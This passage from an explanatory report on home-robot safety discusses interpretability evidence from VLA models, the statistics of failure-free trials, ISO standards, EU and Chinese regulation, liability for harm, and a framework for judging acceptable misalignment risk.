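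Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ while it did one task. While the robot was looking at a different scene, they inserted these activations into the part of the network that produces movements. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the original task. On a real arm, the insertion made the robot switch from the task in its instructions to the researchers' chosen task in all 26 attempts in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. Without the insertion, or with random numbers in its place, it never switched.

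This is strong evidence that the internal numbers help cause the movement, because the movement changed when the researchers changed the numbers. It also suggests that the model had tied its movements to particular scenes, which Grant and colleagues offer as an explanation for why small changes to a scene can make such robots fail. A robot that performs well in its maker's test kitchen may therefore fail in a slightly different one.

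*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies related techniques to two models to locate where they process changes in an instruction's wording. An inspector might eventually use such methods to check whether the instruction "don't film him" affects a robot's movements. So far, though, the results concern tasks and instructions, such as which object goes into which basket. Finding what determines how a robot treats people is much harder than replaying a task, and even a complete explanation of that mechanism would not establish how the robot should treat them.

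### What a thousand clean trials leave open

Suppose a robot has a probability $p$ of failing in any one trial. The chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit is about 0.3%, so a home robot that makes 200 comparable decisions a day could still fail about four times a week.

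| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | At 200 decisions a day, as often as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | once every 1.7 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | once every 17 days |
| 219,000 | 0.0014% | once a year |

These are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower. But 219,000 trials would take five months at one trial a minute, day and night. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each failed once a year would produce about 27 failures a day, which would be tolerable if the failures were badly folded shirts but not if they were burns.

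The calculation also requires the trials to resemble the robot's later work. A thousand trials in one kitchen provide little evidence of how the robot will behave in another where a toddler is present. Strictly, the trials must start again after a software update, unless the maker can show that the update does not affect the behaviour being tested.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, and the test results depend on who that is. When a robot films its owner's housemate on the owner's orders, the owner would record no failures, while the housemate would record one in every trial.

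### What the safety standards cover

Technical standards turn some of these checks into requirements for robot makers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main ones. They are voluntary, but companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification, as Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation explains in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The table gives the latest status available in December 2026.

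| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Current edition, with a replacement in final approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published in early 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industrial workplaces, including humanoids | Committee draft in June 2026, with publication planned for about May 2028 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft in April 2026 |

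The most relevant standard for home robots is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision addresses how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

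Industrial robots have had numerical limits for longer. A 2016 ISO specification set maximum contact forces for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons of sustained force on the chest and 65 on the face. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard, added the rules for robots that work alongside people. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes this as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work.

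Humanoids fit none of these documents well. A study group of the engineering association IEEE concluded that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, and a humanoid is neither (IEEE, 2025). The new draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, addresses this problem, but only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover household robots or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A humanoid in a home therefore still falls under ISO 13482.

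Judging by their published scopes, none of these standards sets a rule for choosing between two people's wishes. BSI, the British standards body, describes ISO 13482 as limited mainly to hazards of human care, with pets and property included where appropriate. That might help protect the housemate's folder, but not his wish to stay off camera. Britain's BS 8611, first published in 2016, comes closer because it gives designers guidance on ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy, but it doesn't specify whose privacy or convenience should prevail.

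*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and gave less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social or ethical questions.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a machine built to that standard meets the regulation's requirements that the standard covers. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* links the revised service-robot standard to both the old and the new machinery law, and the Institute for Standardization of Serbia links the draft standard for humanoid robots to the new law.

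Under the regulation, makers may assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must examine machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits someone. A planning model that decides whom to film does not perform a safety function, so it does not need this examination. The regulation also requires makers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine, but it mainly addresses injury and health.

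The AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Its risk-management duties for high-risk systems include risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so they can cover privacy and discrimination. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

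Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, is acceptable. Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after all precautions have been taken. The article does not define "acceptable" and leaves that judgement largely to the company that wants to sell the system. The requirement may never apply to an ordinary home robot. As adopted in 2024, the act treated AI in a product as high-risk only if product law required an outside assessment and the AI either had a safety role or was itself the product.

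### Registration and ethics rules in China

China has focused on making each humanoid robot traceable. A specification introduced in May 2026 gives each one a 29-character code identifying its country, maker, model and serial number. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that makers must register all robots sold or used in the country and recall models with common defects. By then, more than 28,000 robots had codes.

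On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that the public could comment on this and eight other proposed mandatory standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, from 3 to 9 December. The consultation concerns the plan to write the standard, so its exact wording is not yet settled. The plan includes a tamper-proof code for each robot, which suggests that the May specification does not yet have the force of a mandatory national standard.

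Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the proposed rules would require informed consent for data collection, automatic safeguards in private settings and deletion of data within set periods. They would also prohibit robots from encouraging emotional dependence. Earlier Chinese guidelines addressed machine objectives directly by telling developers not to optimise for longer use or deeper attachment, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*.

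These proposals deal with privacy more directly than the ISO standards. They seem mostly to address a conflict between the maker and the user, such as when a company profits from a lonely person's attachment to its robot. The final standard would have to settle whether the housemate's refusal of consent overrides the owner's agreement.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a home robot spills hot oil on a visitor. One company built the robot, another supplied its vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the owner had told the robot to hurry. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive would govern the visitor's claim against the companies if the robot came onto the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whereas the 1985 directive left unclear whether software counted as one.

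The visitor has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim from the robot's maker, and also from the software supplier if a defect in its model made the robot defective. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, and they divide the cost between themselves afterwards. Terms of use cannot take away her right to claim. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is among those who can be liable in its place.

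The owner's impatience does not reduce what the companies owe the visitor if a defect also contributed to the harm. If the robot had no defect, the visitor would have to claim from the owner under national rules on fault. The Commission announced in 2025 it was withdrawing a separate proposal for an AI liability directive, so these rules still differ between countries.

Liability is less clear when a robot does exactly what its owner wants. If the owner orders it to take away a relative's crutches and the relative falls, the owner is responsible for the order. The maker might also be liable, because courts judge a defect partly by foreseeable misuse, and Azeem and colleagues' tests have made this misuse easy to foresee. But there is no settled rule yet that a robot is defective if it fails to refuse a human order.

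Proof is often the main difficulty because the companies hold the records. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. China's registration system has a related purpose. In *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), the official Xie Shaofeng explains that without trustworthy real-time data, it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect after an accident. A serial number identifies the robot but cannot show how the accident happened. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* notes that the code does not determine who is responsible, and that neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent system.

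The housemate who objects to filming gets little from product liability law, because the directive does not compensate people for loss of privacy alone. He would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which exempts purely household activities. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Ryneš* case that a home camera covering the street falls outside that exemption. A passer-by filmed by the door camera may therefore have a stronger claim against the owner than a housemate filmed in their shared living room. The exemption does not protect a company that uses the recordings for its own purposes, such as training robots.

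### Acceptable misalignment

If no check can exclude every failure, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In October 2026, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues proposed in *Acceptable Misalignment* that this decision should be central to alignment for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, and consider two ways of attempting it.

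One approach to value alignment is to build a robot that is a moral agent and chooses to do right. This might require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build. Creating such a being as a tool would also be ethically doubtful, and the robot might still not share human values.

One approach to alignment is to give the robot a set of values to follow. Whoever chooses them may not represent everyone. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that misalignment will keep occurring, and that even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable.

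They compare this to a playground. Its designers can't prevent every fall, but they can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. In the same way, the residual risk from a robot's misalignment is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is limited. This depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, but also on how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can undo it.
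- The risk is justified. It matters who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
- The judgement is open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in hotter summers.

The framework introduces robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and remove misleading features, such as eyes that cannot see. Experts and other stakeholders then decide whether it suits a particular setting, whether the setting needs to change, or whether the robot should be kept out. Next, the robot works in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where several overseers gradually widen its tasks and stop it from learning unwanted behaviour. This produces a list of permitted behaviours. In the last stage, private users can have the robot, but what it learns from them must stay within that list. For private use, van Lier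 and colleagues suggest rules like those for pets, with licences for specialised robots, insurance, and a team that can remove dangerous robots.

The staged approach is a sensible way to gather evidence. Suppose ten robots each make 200 decisions a day in a hospital for 100 days without a serious failure. By the earlier formula, a home robot making comparable decisions could still have about one serious failure a year. That would be far too many if the failure could kill someone, but the organisation would at least have found the more frequent faults first. The figure also holds only if the home is like the hospital, and a home has things a hospital doesn't, such as a jigsaw on the kitchen table, and far fewer people watching the robot.

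It is less clear who accepts the risk on behalf of bystanders. Van Lier and colleagues recognise this problem in their second condition, since even a small risk can fall unfairly on people who had no say. Their procedure only partly solves it. Experts choose the setting and the organisation's stakeholders help to set the norms, but the final stage concerns the individual user. The housemate may never have visited the museum where the robot learned its limits. The list of permitted behaviours is supposed to exclude anything that helps the user to the detriment of others, which would protect the housemate if the organisation had considered filming at home. Van Lier and colleagues do not say who would oversee the stages or what laws would enforce them.

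Asking every bystander to accept the risk from a robot would be unworkable. Drivers do not ask each pedestrian to accept the risk from their cars; legislatures set the rules, and compulsory insurance pays many of the people drivers injure. A similar arrangement could work for brief encounters with robots on the pavement. It is much less convincing for people who live with a robot they do not own, because they are easy to identify and ask, and the owner's acceptance of the risk should not count as theirs.

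The impossibility argument may also be too broad, since parents, schools and courts face the same four difficulties with human beings. People don't fully agree on which values to teach, the values change, and no child learns them perfectly. These difficulties don't make it a mistake to try to raise better people. They show that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment in every situation, but it may still be possible for some robots. A robot lawnmower, for example, might do everything anyone could reasonably ask if it stays on its owner's lawn, stops for people and runs only at agreed hours. The argument is more persuasive for the general-purpose learning robots that van Lier and colleagues have in mind.

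People face the same difficulties when they decide which risks are acceptable. Someone has to choose the experts, and the experts have to decide whether an hour of unwanted filming is worse than a bruise. If disagreement about values rules out full alignment, it also rules out a standard of acceptable risk that everyone shares. Van Lier and colleagues can reply that people who disagree about what a good life is often agree on which injuries to prevent, and that their framework expects its judgements to change. That reply is more convincing for hot oil and falling humanoids than for the camera, where the owner and her housemate disagree about whether there is any harm to limit.
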